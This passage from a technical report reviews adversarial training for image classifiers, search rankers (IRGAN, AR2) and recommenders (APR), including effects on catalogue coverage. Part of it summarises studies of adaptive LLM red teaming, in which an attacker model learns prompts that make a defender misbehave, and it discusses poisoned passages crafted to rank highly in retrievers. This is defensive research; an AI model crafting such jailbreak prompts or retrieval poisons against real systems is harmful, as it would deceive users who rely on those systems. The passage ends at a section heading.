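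*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead describes the failure as the model learning to make its gradient useless to the attacker. The two accounts are compatible, since a one-step attacker relies entirely on the gradient at its starting point. Later remedies include learned starting points, larger random noise without clipping, and a penalty that keeps the gradients at the clean and altered images similar. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews these and argues that they still don't adequately explain the mechanism. *SORA* (2026) still includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging whether newer fast methods avoid the failure.

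Checking for overfitting to the training attack takes little computation. Wong and colleagues ran five steps of PGD on one batch of training images after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy suddenly dropped. Developers who shorten a text attacker's search to save money could make a similar check by running the full search on a few queries.

### Training on one kind of change and testing on another

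Even a thorough attacker covers only the changes its budget allows. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on one kind of change and tested them on others. One attacker could change every pixel by up to 4/255. Another had a limit on the sum of its changes, called an $\ell_1$ budget. This limit was about a sixth of the total change available to the first attacker, but the second could concentrate its changes on a few pixels.

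The model trained on per-pixel changes kept 71.0% accuracy against them. Its accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could use whichever of per-pixel or concentrated changes did more damage to each image, and to 8.7% when the choice was between per-pixel changes and small rotations or shifts. This attack overfitting was less severe for the model trained on concentrated changes, which kept 53.1% accuracy when the attacker could choose between concentrated and per-pixel changes.

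Training on whichever change was more damaging for each image raised accuracy to 61.1% against an attacker who could choose between per-pixel and concentrated changes, compared with the 66.2% possible without any trade-off. Training against two attacks separately does not guarantee protection against their combination. A model trained similarly on per-pixel changes and rotations reached 65.7% against an attacker who used one or the other, but only 56.0% against one who combined weaker versions of both in the same image.

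Tramèr and Boneh explain the trade-off by the features a model relies on, and they prove it for a simple two-class problem. Each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that usually matches the class, and many weak features that match it only slightly. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.02 in one class and −0.02 in the other and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages 200 or −200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class about 98% of the time. An attacker who may change every feature by 0.04 can turn an average of 200 into −200 but hardly affects the strong feature. An attacker with a total budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature but moves the sum by only 2. By their theorem, no classifier can have an average error below 50% across these two attacks, which is the error of a model that always gives the same answer.

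The ranking game assumed that a model could suppress gibberish or synonym swaps but not both, whereas here the same kind of conflict follows from the data. Experiments are needed to determine whether real text retrievers face this conflict. The CIFAR-10 results suggest a milder conflict than the theorem does.

*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) also found that robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another and can even reduce robustness to it. It recommends testing with many kinds and sizes of change. Training on many kinds takes a lot of computation, because each attack adds more. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) proposes choosing among the attacks at random during training, which keeps the amount of computation constant.

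### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

A model can also appear to resist an attack because the attacker's search fails, even though a damaging input exists within the budget. Gradient masking is the case in which the gradient gives the attacker no useful direction. Tramèr and Boneh found a clear example on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits where most pixels are black, with value 0. They trained a model against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and its first layer learned filters of the form

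$$z = \max\big(0,\; \alpha(x - 0.3)\big)$$

with $\alpha$ positive. A black pixel has no effect on such a filter until its value passes 0.3. The training attacker cannot raise it that far, so against that attacker the defence is real. An attacker with a total budget can raise a few pixels well past 0.3, but at $x = 0$ the slope is zero, so a gradient search has no reason to try. The model therefore did well against gradient attacks with a total budget and broke under attacks that use only the model's decisions.

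Training against all the attacks did not solve this. Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST models on three kinds of budget at once, using gradient attacks for each, and the models learned the same thresholds. Accuracy fell to about 52% when the test included gradient-free attacks. The training loss would not have shown the problem, because the masked model had a lower loss against gradient attacks with a total budget than a model that was trained specifically on those attacks and appeared genuinely robust.

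This is why testers need adaptive attacks, which they choose by studying how the defence works and avoiding anything it may have disabled. If gradients may be masked, the tester can start from many random points, prepare the attack on another model, or search using only the target model's scores or decisions. Wong and colleagues recall a long list of published defences that looked strong until somebody attacked them properly.

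HotFlip also relies on gradients, so masked gradients could lead it to choose the wrong tokens and make a retriever appear robust. A low HotFlip success rate after adversarial training is therefore weak evidence of robustness until someone also tests the retriever with a search that needs only its scores, or with a document generator trained against the finished retriever.

### Should the attacker and defender use the same loss?

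In the min-max objective, the attacker maximizes the same loss that the defender minimizes. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this is a mistake. Both sides care about classification error, which is either 0 or 1 for each image and so has no useful gradient. Trainers replace it with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right class. Cross-entropy suits the defender because, after scaling, it is an upper bound on the error, so minimizing it also keeps the error low. The attacker has no such guarantee, since raising an upper bound on the error need not raise the error itself.

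In an example with ten classes, adapted from theirs, one perturbation leaves the right class with probability 0.11, one wrong class with 0.09 and the other eight with 0.10 each. The cross-entropy is 2.21, but the classifier is still right. Another perturbation gives the right class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, so the classifier is wrong, although the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first perturbation, which does not cause an error.

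Their alternative is for the attacker to maximise the margin

$$\max_{j \neq y}\; \big[f_\theta(x+\delta)_j - f_\theta(x+\delta)_y\big]$$

where $f_\theta(x+\delta)_j$ is the model's score for class $j$ and $y$ is the right class. A positive margin means a misclassification. In their algorithm, BETA, the attacker runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the best result, while the defender still minimises cross-entropy on it. This makes the game non-zero-sum, because the players no longer have exactly opposite objectives. Robey and colleagues report that BETA matches AutoAttack, a stronger and more complicated standard test, and that training with it gives robustness comparable to standard methods without robust overfitting. Robey restates the argument in a thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025).

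The reasoning about the attacker seems right, but the guarantee assumes that the attacker finds the true maximum, and a gradient search may not find it. The searches also multiply the computation by nine for CIFAR-10 and by 999 for ImageNet.

Robey and colleagues also suggest that the wrong loss causes robust overfitting, which is less convincing. An attacker with the wrong objective can make a model look more robust than it is, but this does not explain why Rice and colleagues saw error rise on test images and fall on training images under the same kind of attack. They also saw no severe overfitting after adding the 500,000 extra images without changing the attacker's objective, so the amount of data evidently matters too. Two-class problems would be a cleaner test, because in them cross-entropy always rises with the margin and the two attackers therefore have the same objective. If robust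 overfitting still occurred, the choice of loss could not explain it.

For a retriever, the objection applies when one poison has to serve several queries, but not when there is one query and one poison. In the latter case, raising InfoNCE means raising the poison's score, which can only improve its rank. With two queries, suppose a document needs a similarity of 0.80 to enter the top-k for either. A poison with similarities of 0.79 and 0.79 enters neither top-k, while one with 0.90 and 0.50 enters one, despite its lower average. HotFlip can select the first poison when it moves a passage towards a cluster of queries. Training against HotFlip would then give the defender weaker examples than the budget allows.

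### When the attacker is a trained model

PGD starts a new search for every image, so its earlier searches don't affect later ones. A document generator carries over what it learned in training, and its attacks may become less varied as it learns. Two 2026 papers measured this effect in language models, where an attacker model learns to write prompts that make a defender model misbehave and the defender learns to refuse them. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), the attacker was rewarded only for success, and each run alternated two attacker updates with one defender update for 12 rounds. Tava measured how far apart the attacks for the same test case were in an embedding space. By the end of three runs, this spread had fallen to between 61% and 63% of the untrained attacker's, or between 68% and 72% when comparing attacks of similar length. The success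 rate of first attempts against the original defender rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) looks for the cause of the drop in attacker diversity. The later paper reanalyses the earlier one's three runs and adds three new ones, so it is only partly independent evidence. The new runs used the same random seed, and each changed one setting from ordinary co-training. The figures show the remaining spread as a percentage of the untrained attacker's.

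| Run | After 12 attacker updates | After 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender also learns | 89% | 55% |
| Defender frozen | 50% | 52% |
| Defender learns, attacker's learning rate halved | 99.5% | 71% |

The attacker narrowed even when the defender never changed, so the narrowing does not require a defender that blocks old attacks. Updating the defender seems to have delayed the narrowing, but each setting was run only once, and two of the runs had diverged before their settings differed. The defender's updates were also small, and stronger ones might have had a different effect.

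Tava also ruled out the limit on the number of attacks used per update as a cause, and found that unusually large updates were not the main cause. Longer attacks explained part of the measured fall. The most likely cause is the reward. In all 72 updates of the earlier runs, successful attacks were more alike than valid attacks overall, and in the new runs an attack that resembled a previous success was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed. Rewarding only success would therefore keep making the attacker more repetitive. Tava did not test this directly, either by changing the reward or by measuring whether each update made the successful attacks more probable.

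A generator trained against a retriever could start producing less varied text for the same reason, since its reward is usually a high rank for its document. The defender would then train on new text at every step but with less and less variety, the condition that Wong and colleagues blame for the failure of one-step training. Developers can watch for this by measuring how varied the generated poisons are, along with their success rate.

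## IRGAN: an attacker that picks documents for a search ranker

*IRGAN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) trained an attacker that picks existing documents from a search collection instead of writing new ones. Another model learned to tell these picks from documents that people had marked as relevant. The name combines information retrieval with generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks in which a generator produces data and a discriminator separates them from real data. *Evaluating a Generative Adversarial Framework for Information Retrieval* (Deshpande and Khapra, 2020) describes IRGAN as the first concrete formulation of GANs for retrieval.

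Wang and colleagues built IRGAN to make search results more relevant. They never tested its resistance to manipulation, so its relevance scores are not evidence of security. But its training loop has the same form as a defence against poisons, and it provides the earliest evidence in this report of how that loop behaves when the ranker's attacker is a model that learns gradually.

### One objective for two models

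The generator gives every document a score $g_\theta(q,d)$ and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax:

$$p_\theta(d\mid q) = \frac{\exp(g_\theta(q,d)/\tau)}{\sum_{d'} \exp(g_\theta(q,d')/\tau)}$$

It then draws documents at random with these probabilities. The discriminator has its own score $f_\phi(q,d)$, from which it estimates the probability $D(d\mid q) = \sigma(f_\phi(q,d))$ that a document is relevant and not one of the generator's picks. Here $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$ squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. Both models optimise one objective with opposite signs:

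$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \sum_q \Big( \mathbb{E}_{d \sim p_{\text{true}}}\big[\log D(d\mid q)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{d \sim p_\theta}\big[\log\big(1 - D(d\mid q)\big)\big] \Big)$$

The defender here, the discriminator, maximises the objective because it measures the defender's success rather than its loss. Suppose the discriminator scores a relevant document 0.9 and one of the generator's picks 0.2. The objective is then $\log 0.9 + \log(1 - 0.2) = -0.33$. If the generator instead picks a document that the discriminator scores 0.7, the objective drops to −1.31.

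Training alternates between the two models.

1. The trainer prepares both models on the labelled data.
2. With the discriminator frozen, the generator samples several documents for each query, and the trainer makes the documents that the discriminator scored highly more probable. This goes on for a number of passes.
3. With the generator frozen, the trainer samples documents from it, treats them as negatives, mixes them with the labelled relevant documents and trains the discriminator on both, again for a number of passes.
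4. The trainer returns to step 2 until the results stop improving.

The game has a Nash equilibrium if the true distribution of relevant documents is known. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs $p_{\text{true}}/(p_{\text{true}}+p_\theta)$. When the generator matches the true distribution, this output is one half for every document and neither side can improve. Wang and colleagues note that in practice nobody knows the true distribution, and that how the models would converge to the equilibrium is "still an open problem".

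This equilibrium would be of little use to a defender even if training reached it. The attacker would be submitting relevant documents in the right proportions, and the discriminator would give every document a score of one half, so it could not rank them. In a game against poisons, the solution is a defender that ranks the attacker's documents low. IRGAN differs because its attacker may pick relevant documents, and the objective rewards it for doing so. Wang and colleagues therefore used the generator as the final ranker in their main version, which they call pointwise because it judges documents one at a time.

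In IRGAN's pairwise version, each training example is a pair of documents ordered by relevance. The generator replaces the more relevant document in a labelled pair with one it picks, and the discriminator learns to tell the resulting pairs from real ones. In this version, the discriminator became a better ranker than the generator.

### Learning from discrete picks

IRGAN's generator can't follow a gradient as PGD does, because there is no small step from one document to the next. The probability of each choice does change smoothly, however, and REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method from 1992, makes use of this. If $r(d)$ is the reward for picking document $d$, then

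$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{d\sim p_\theta}\big[r(d)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{d\sim p_\theta}\big[r(d)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(d\mid q)\big]$$

because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. The trainer can estimate the right-hand side by averaging over a few sampled documents, without computing any gradient through the discriminator.

The objective as written gives the reward $\log(1+e^{f})$. Many GANs use $\log \sigma(f)$ instead, but this is a very large negative number when the discriminator confidently rejects a pick, as it often does early in training. Such rewards can make the generator's parameters explode. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues used $2\sigma(f) - 1$, which stays between −1 and 1. This subtracts a constant baseline of 0.5 from the discriminator's output and doubles the result.

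A baseline leaves the average update unchanged but can greatly change how much individual updates vary. Suppose the generator picks document A or document B with equal probability, and the discriminator gives them 0.10 and 0.04. Their rewards are −0.80 and −0.92. At a learning rate of 1, REINFORCE changes A's score by half the reward if the generator drew A, and by minus half the reward if it drew B. The change is either −0.40 or +0.46, so it averages +0.03. This is the right direction, but half of all updates lower the better document's score. With a baseline of 0.07, the discriminator's average output for this query, the change would be +0.03 whichever document the generator drew.

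Wang and colleagues describe a baseline of this second kind in their main text, but they used the constant 0.5 in their experiments. That value would be right at the equilibrium, where the discriminator gives every document 0.5, but it can be far off early in training.

### Results on web search

The web-search experiment used MQ2008-semi, a public collection with 784 queries. Each query has on average about 5 documents marked relevant and about 1,000 unlabelled ones. Both models are small networks with one hidden layer. For each query and document, they receive 46 numbers, such as a keyword-matching score, instead of the text. LambdaRank, the best of the earlier methods tested, reached a precision at 5 (the share of the top five documents labelled relevant) of 0.1352. The pointwise IRGAN reached 0.1657 and the pairwise one 0.1676, and both gains were statistically significant.

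These precisions are consistent with a test set of 105 queries, which would have 525 places across its top-five results. If so, LambdaRank filled 71 of those places with relevant documents, and the two versions of IRGAN filled 87 and 88. Both versions made a sizeable gain over LambdaRank but differed from each other by only one document.

The learning curves levelled off after about 150 training passes for the pointwise version and 60 for the pairwise one. From then on, the better of the generator and discriminator in each version stayed above LambdaRank. The level curves don't show that the game reached equilibrium, and the pairwise version can't have reached it, because its discriminator was ranking well. The curve fluctuated more on film recommendation, where Wang and colleagues suggest early stopping.

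Jain and Kamath (2019), in *Proximal Policy Optimization for Improved Convergence in IRGAN*, report that IRGAN's training was highly unstable, often got stuck and depended heavily on the random seed. They suspected that the cause was the long blocks of training against a frozen opponent, and replaced them with one gradient step for each model in turn. Precision at 5 rose to 0.1692, and to 0.1781 when they also limited how much each update could change the generator's probabilities. The improvement from single steps fits Balcan and colleagues' result for linear classifiers, which lost robustness as soon as the defender took more than one step per round.

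The size of the improvement is uncertain. Jain and Kamath report all their scores as means over five seeds, but their scores for the original IRGAN match those published in 2017 to four decimal places, which five new runs would be very unlikely to produce.

### Why the greediest setting was not the best

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the generator favors its highest-scoring documents. The table shows how often the generator would pick each of four documents with invented scores.

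| Document's score | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 0.2$ | $\tau$ close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 36% | 69% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 29% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 6% | 0% |
| 0.0 | 13% | 0.5% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues found that ranking improved as they raised the temperature from 0 to 0.2 and got worse beyond that. They saw the same pattern in film recommendation. The hardest negatives are therefore not always the most useful, since a temperature of zero would select only those.

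They don't test why, but false negatives are a likely reason. In MQ2008-semi an unlabelled document may be one that nobody judged, and the documents the generator scores highest are the most likely to be relevant. A generator at temperature zero would keep giving the discriminator these documents as negative examples. It would also keep picking the same few documents for each query, so the negative examples would vary little.

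Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Theories Behind Hard Negative Sampling for Recommendation*, give a further reason that would hold even with perfect labels. They study a recommender that draws negatives from a softmax over its own scores, and show that this approximates training against a worst case:

$$\max_{Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{d\sim Q}\big[\mathcal{L}(d)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,U) \le \rho$$

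The attacker chooses a distribution $Q$ over the negatives, $U$ is the uniform distribution, and the KL divergence measures how far $Q$ departs from it. The limit $\rho$ does the work of a perturbation budget, except that it restricts how selectively the attacker may pick and not how far it may alter a document. The matching temperature is roughly

$$\tau \approx \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathcal{L})}{2\rho}}$$

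so a low temperature means a large budget.

The right budget depends on $k$. Shi and colleagues connect top-k precision with a measure that counts only the hardest fraction $k/N$ of the $N$ negatives, which corresponds to $\rho = \log(N/k)$. With 1,000 negatives, the formula gives a temperature of 0.31 standard deviations of the loss for a top 5 and 0.47 for a top 100. In their simulations with random rankings, most top-k metrics had a correlation above 0.8 with this kind of measure at the best cut-off, but below 0.4 when all negatives counted equally. A cut-off that was too narrow also lowered the correlation. The theorem covers a model that samples from its own scores, so it is only an analogy for IRGAN, which has a separate generator. It still suggests that a developer defending a top 5 should want harder examples than one defending a top 100.

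### Removing the generator

To test whether the generator contributes anything, Deshpande and Khapra built two systems without one. In Single-D, one discriminator draws its negatives from the collection in proportion to its own outputs. In Dual-D, two discriminators draw negatives for each other, and one of them, chosen at random, does the ranking at test time. The table gives their comparison, using precision at 5 for web search and films and precision at 1 for question answering.

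| Model | Web search | Film recommendation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 0.1352 | 0.3474 | 0.629 |
| IRGAN, pointwise | 0.1657 | 0.3750 | – |
| IRGAN, pairwise | 0.1676 | – | 0.616 |
| Single-D | 0.1676 | 0.3675 | 0.614 |
| Dual-D | 0.1733 | 0.3450 | 0.623 |

Deshpande and Khapra conclude that their systems match or beat IRGAN on two of the three tasks. On web search, Single-D has the same precision as the pairwise IRGAN. If the test set did have 105 queries, Dual-D leads by three documents, and they picked the best of three random seeds for it. These results are reason to doubt that the generator is needed, but they don't show that Dual-D is better.

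On question answering, they could not reproduce the 0.644 that Wang and colleagues reported for IRGAN, even with the original seeds. The highest figure in that column belongs to LambdaCNN, an earlier method that also finds hard negatives with the model it is training. Wang and colleagues noted that about a third of the answers sampled by LambdaCNN and IRGAN differed, and took this as a sign that a separate generator is effective. This difference doesn't show that the generator's samples were better, and about two thirds of the samples were apparently the same.

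IRGAN did best on recommendation. Its lead over Single-D was 0.0075, or about 35 films across 943 users with five recommendations each. Deshpande and Khapra call this lead negligible and count it as 7 more mistakes, which leaves out the five recommendations per user. Dual-D scored slightly below the best earlier method. Wang and colleagues had also tested IRGAN on the much larger Netflix dataset, where it scored 0.4335 against 0.3790 for the best earlier method. Deshpande and Khapra did not repeat that test.

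These gains depend on the choice of baselines. *An Evaluation Study of Generative Adversarial Networks for Collaborative Filtering* (Pérez Maurera, Ferrari Dacrema and Cremonesi, 2022) re-examined CFGAN, a later recommender whose generator produces whole user profiles. With every model tuned equally, a simple linear model reached a precision at 20 of 0.317, against 0.296 for the best CFGAN, and trained in seconds instead of 25 to 40 minutes. Instability does not explain CFGAN's lower score, since thirty runs gave nearly the same results. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison on IRGAN.

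### The degrading generator

Deshpande and Khapra also argue that the generator does harm. It starts from a pre-trained model, and its ranking performance falls throughout training, whereas a GAN's generator should improve. They say that as it gets worse, the documents it picks become easier to reject and the discriminator learns less from them.

They blame the constant baseline. At the start, the generator mostly picks documents that the discriminator scores far below 0.5, so the updates are mostly noise, as in the example of documents A and B. Their proof shows that a lower bound on the variance rises as these scores fall, so a higher variance is plausible but not proven. They add that relevant documents make up 0.2% of candidates in question answering, 0.5% in web search, and 1.5% in recommendation, where IRGAN did best.

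The curves cited as evidence from the 2017 paper come from the pairwise version. In the pointwise version, the generator improved on the same web-search data with the same constant baseline, so the baseline alone can't explain the decline. Wang and colleagues offer another explanation for question answering, where each question usually has one correct answer and the generator may almost never pick anything that earns a positive reward. Jain and Kamath got better results when they replaced the constant with an average over the generator's own picks, but they changed the sampling and the update rule at the same time.

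The falling curves plot how well the generator ranks relevant documents, which may not show how well it attacks. A generator that specialised in irrelevant documents the discriminator wrongly scores highly would be a poor ranker but a good attacker. Testing whether the generator had become a weaker attacker would require comparing the discriminator's loss on the generator's picks with its loss on the discriminator's own hardest negatives.

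### What a separate attacker can add

Dual-D, which uses a second model, slightly outperforms Single-D on web search and question answering. This suggests that taking negatives from another model helps somewhat, which complicates the case against having one. Deshpande and Khapra compare the benefit to that of an ensemble, in which one model corrects some of the other's errors.

*Adversarial Retriever-Ranker for dense text retrieval* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) kept the separate attacker and got better results. In its system, AR2, the attacker is a dual-encoder retriever that picks negatives for a cross-encoder ranker, whose scores then guide the retriever's next update. On Natural Questions, AR2 placed a correct passage in the top 5 for 77.9% of questions, compared with 75.2% when the same two networks were trained with IRGAN's scheme. AR2 also stayed ahead of a retriever that began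 from the same starting point and mined its own negatives. These comparisons don't isolate the attacker's effect, because the retriever also learned from a stronger model's judgements, which could have helped without adversarial training. The retriever concentrated on fewer documents, as Tava's attacker did, when training left out a penalty that kept its probabilities close to the ranker's. The top-5 rate then fell to 77.3%.

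Park and Chang (2018), in *Adversarial Sampling and Training for Semi-Supervised Information Retrieval*, instead used a single model. They point out that IRGAN's generator samples documents rather than generating them. Their model selects difficult unlabelled documents and shifts the numbers that describe them a small step in the direction that raises the loss, much as FGSM does with pixels. They report a better ranking of the top five on web search than IRGAN's with only 5% of the labelled data.

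IRGAN's generator was easy to replace because each query has only about 1,000 candidates. The discriminator can score them all, and sorting the scores solves the inner maximisation exactly. A separate model can only approximate that sorted list, and it has to learn from noisy rewards while the list keeps changing. The passages an attacker could write are far too numerous to score and sort, so finding the dangerous ones requires a search. The fact that IRGAN can do without its generator is therefore weak evidence that a defence against written poisons could do without an attacker.

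## Adversarial personalised ranking: what happens to diversity in the top-k

IRGAN's attacker picked existing items, whereas the attacker in *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation* (He, He and colleagues, 2018) shifts the vectors a recommender uses to represent its users and items. Training against this attacker, a method called adversarial personalised ranking (APR), made recommendations more accurate, and many later recommenders used it. APR is also one of the few cases in which researchers have measured how adversarial training affects the range of items users see.

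### An attacker that moves vectors

The recommender is a matrix factorisation model. It stores a vector $p_u$ for each user and a vector $q_i$ for each item, and scores each pair by the dot product $p_u \cdot q_i$. This is a dual encoder that uses lookup tables instead of neural networks, with users as queries and items as documents.

The training data record which items each user has chosen. Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), the ordinary training method, pairs a chosen item $i$ with a random item $j$ that the user hasn't chosen, and minimises

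$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BPR}} = -\ln \sigma\big(p_u \cdot q_i - p_u \cdot q_j\big)$$

plus a penalty on long vectors. The loss approaches zero as the chosen item's lead over the other item grows.

An attacker can no more change an item's catalogue number slightly than a word, so He and colleagues let the attacker move each vector by a distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If $\Gamma$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to a vector, the shift is

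$$\Delta = \epsilon\, \frac{\Gamma}{\|\Gamma\|}$$

For a single training pair, the chosen item moves directly away from the user's vector and the other item moves the same distance along it. The defender treats these shifts as constants and takes one gradient step to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta + \Delta)$$

where $\Theta$ stands for all the vectors and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the loss under attack. The attacker then starts again from zero.

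Suppose a user's vector has length 2 and points in the same direction as the difference between the two items' vectors, which also has length 2. The chosen item then scores 4 higher than the other. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the attacker shortens the user's vector to 1.5 and the difference to 1, since both items' vectors move. The lead falls to 1.5 and the loss rises from 0.02 to 0.20.

### Accuracy and robustness

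He et al. trained the model with BPR for 1,000 passes before switching to APR. They hid one item each user had chosen and measured the hit ratio, the share of users whose hidden item appeared in the top 100. They also measured NDCG, which gives more credit when the hidden item ranks higher. The last two columns show how much NDCG fell when they shifted the finished model's vectors with $\epsilon = 0.5$.

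| Dataset | Hit ratio, BPR | Hit ratio, APR | NDCG lost, BPR | NDCG lost, APR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (businesses) | 0.172 | 0.189 | 22.1% | 4.7% |
| Pinterest (images) | 0.340 | 0.360 | 9.5% | 2.6% |
| Gowalla (places visited) | 0.507 | 0.576 | 26.3% | 2.9% |

Continuing to train with BPR for the same number of passes barely improved accuracy, so the extra training time doesn't explain APR's gain. APR also beat IRGAN by 5.9% on average, and He and colleagues describe it as much easier to train. However, they stop training when validation accuracy starts to fall, and accuracy dropped sharply when $\epsilon$ was above 1.

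The robustness figures are harder to interpret because APR also makes the vectors longer, as He and colleagues found, and this reduces the relative effect of a shift of fixed length. In the example above, doubling every vector raises the lead from 4 to 16, and the same attack leaves 10.5. The attacker now removes 34% of the lead instead of 63%, although no ranking has changed. He and colleagues point out that longer vectors alone can't explain the better accuracy, but they may explain part of the robustness. A retriever that scores by cosine similarity ignores length, so it could not gain robustness this way.

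The test also doesn't represent an outside attacker, who can't change the model's vectors directly. Xiangnan He and colleagues wanted better recommendations for unseen choices, and they call attacks with fake user profiles a separate line of research. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024) connects this kind of training to those attacks. According to its theorems, the training reduces error more than ordinary training does, even on poisoned data, if the shift in each user's vector stays below a limit that depends on the vector's length. Within that limit, larger shifts help more.

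### A test with more steps

APR trains against a one-step attacker. Some image classifiers trained this way had no defence against multi-step attacks, and *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (2020) raised the same concern about APR. Merra's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems* (2021), gives results for users of the music service Last.fm. The defended model's NDCG fell from 0.242 to 0.215 under a one-step attack and to 0.111 under a 50-step attack. The undefended model's fell from 0.203 to 0.122 under one step and to 0.005 under 50.

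APR therefore kept some protection but lost more than half of its accuracy. The two attackers have unequal budgets as the thesis defines them, although Merra presents this as a comparison at equal budgets. The one-step attacker moves each vector by a total distance of 0.5. The multi-step attacker may change each of the vector's 64 numbers by up to 0.5, which allows a total distance of 4. With steps of 0.125, it can move a vector farther than the one-step attacker does by its fifth step.

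The same problem affects Merra's finding that 25 steps with $\epsilon = 0.1$ do as much damage as one step with $\epsilon = 0.5$. Each of the 25 steps is a quarter of $\epsilon$, so together they can add up to a shift of 0.625. The experiment shows that APR weakens against larger shifts, as He and colleagues had also found, but we can't tell from it whether APR overfitted to one-step attacks.

### Two meanings of diversity

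Diversity can mean variety within one result list or coverage of the catalogue across all lists. A common measure of variety within a list $L$ of $k$ items is the average dissimilarity of its pairs:

$$\mathrm{ILD}(L) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{a<b} \big(1 - \mathrm{sim}(a,b)\big)$$

Coverage is the share of the catalogue $I$ that appears in at least one user's list:

$$\mathrm{Coverage} = \frac{\big|\bigcup_u L_u\big|}{|I|}$$

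Coverage often falls because of popularity bias, a recommender's tendency to favour items that many users have already chosen. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) notes that this can limit the exposure of the long tail, the many items that few users have chosen. One measure of the bias is the average number of past choices per recommended item.

An invented bookshop sells six books: crime novels A and B, cookbooks C and D, and travel guides E and F. A, C and E have sold 100 copies each, and the others 10 each. Two recommenders each show two books to three users.

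| | Recommender 1 | Recommender 2 |
|---|---|---|
| User who next buys A | A, B | A, C |
| User who next buys C | C, D | C, E |
| User who next buys E | E, F | E, A |
| Hit ratio | 100% | 100% |
| Coverage | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Average copies sold | 55 | 100 |
| Variety within each list | 0 | 1 |

Both recommenders put the right book first for every user, so they are equally accurate. The second covers half as much of the catalogue and favours bestsellers. However, each of its lists is more varied than the first recommender's if two books have a dissimilarity of 1 when their subjects differ and 0 when they are the same.

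### What adversarial training did to coverage

Merra, extending earlier work with three colleagues, compared BPR and APR on five datasets, ranging from 943 users and 1,682 films to 25,677 users and 25,815 businesses. Each model was first trained with BPR, then either continued with BPR or switched to APR for the same number of passes. The table shows results for the top 50, with BPR's figure first. The long tail here is the least popular 80% of items.

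| Dataset | Recall | Coverage | Share of long-tail items in lists | Average popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 0.387 → 0.397 | 71.2% → 71.2% | 28.9% → 28.4% | 177 → 177 |
| Last.fm | 0.015 → 0.016 | 20.0% → 18.1% | 0.9% → 0.7% | 111 → 114 |
| Amazon | 0.208 → 0.213 | 99.4% → 90.6% | 35.4% → 28.3% | 107 → 131 |
| MovieLens 1M | 0.275 → 0.285 | 76.2% → 70.8% | 18.2% → 14.1% | 1,072 → 1,181 |
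| Yelp | 0.099 → 0.107 | 77.7% → 44.4% | 14.3% → 5.9% | 205 → 271 |

On Yelp, about 8,600 businesses no longer appeared in any user's top 50. Coverage fell more on sparser datasets, with the largest drop on Yelp, the sparsest, and no drop on MovieLens 100K, the densest, though five datasets are too few to establish a rule. Novelty fell on all five, by 0.3% to 7.4%. It is the average of $\log_2(|U|/|U_i|)$, where $|U|$ is the number of users and $|U_i|$ is the number who have chosen item $i$.

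Merra also reports hit rates separately for popular and long-tail items. On Yelp, the rate for popular hidden items rose from 15.5% to 17.5%, while the rate for long-tail ones fell from 2.2% to 1.2%. Long-tail hit rates fell on three datasets and stayed the same on the other two, so all of the gain in average accuracy came from popular items. Average accuracy therefore doesn't show the loss to users looking for unusual items.

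The accuracy gains may be slightly too high, because Merra chose the settings with the best recall on the test data, from 20 combinations for APR but only three learning rates for BPR. The gain in recall was statistically significant only on the two largest datasets. When Merra varied the attack's size and weight, novelty was mostly below BPR's, so the loss of diversity does not seem to come from one unlucky setting. The settings that improved accuracy did not improve novelty.

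Another chapter of the thesis gives coverage for top-10 lists, with $\epsilon$ fixed at 0.5. Coverage fell from 2,247 to 1,486 films on MovieLens 1M and from 6,220 to 3,847 artists on a larger Last.fm dataset. The MovieLens loss is 34%, compared with 7% in the top-50 experiment, but the list length and the training settings both differed, so either could explain the larger loss.

High coverage can accompany poor recommendations. When Merra attacked the undefended Last.fm model for 25 steps, its coverage rose by 76% while its accuracy fell to about that of random recommendations.

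### Why popular items gain

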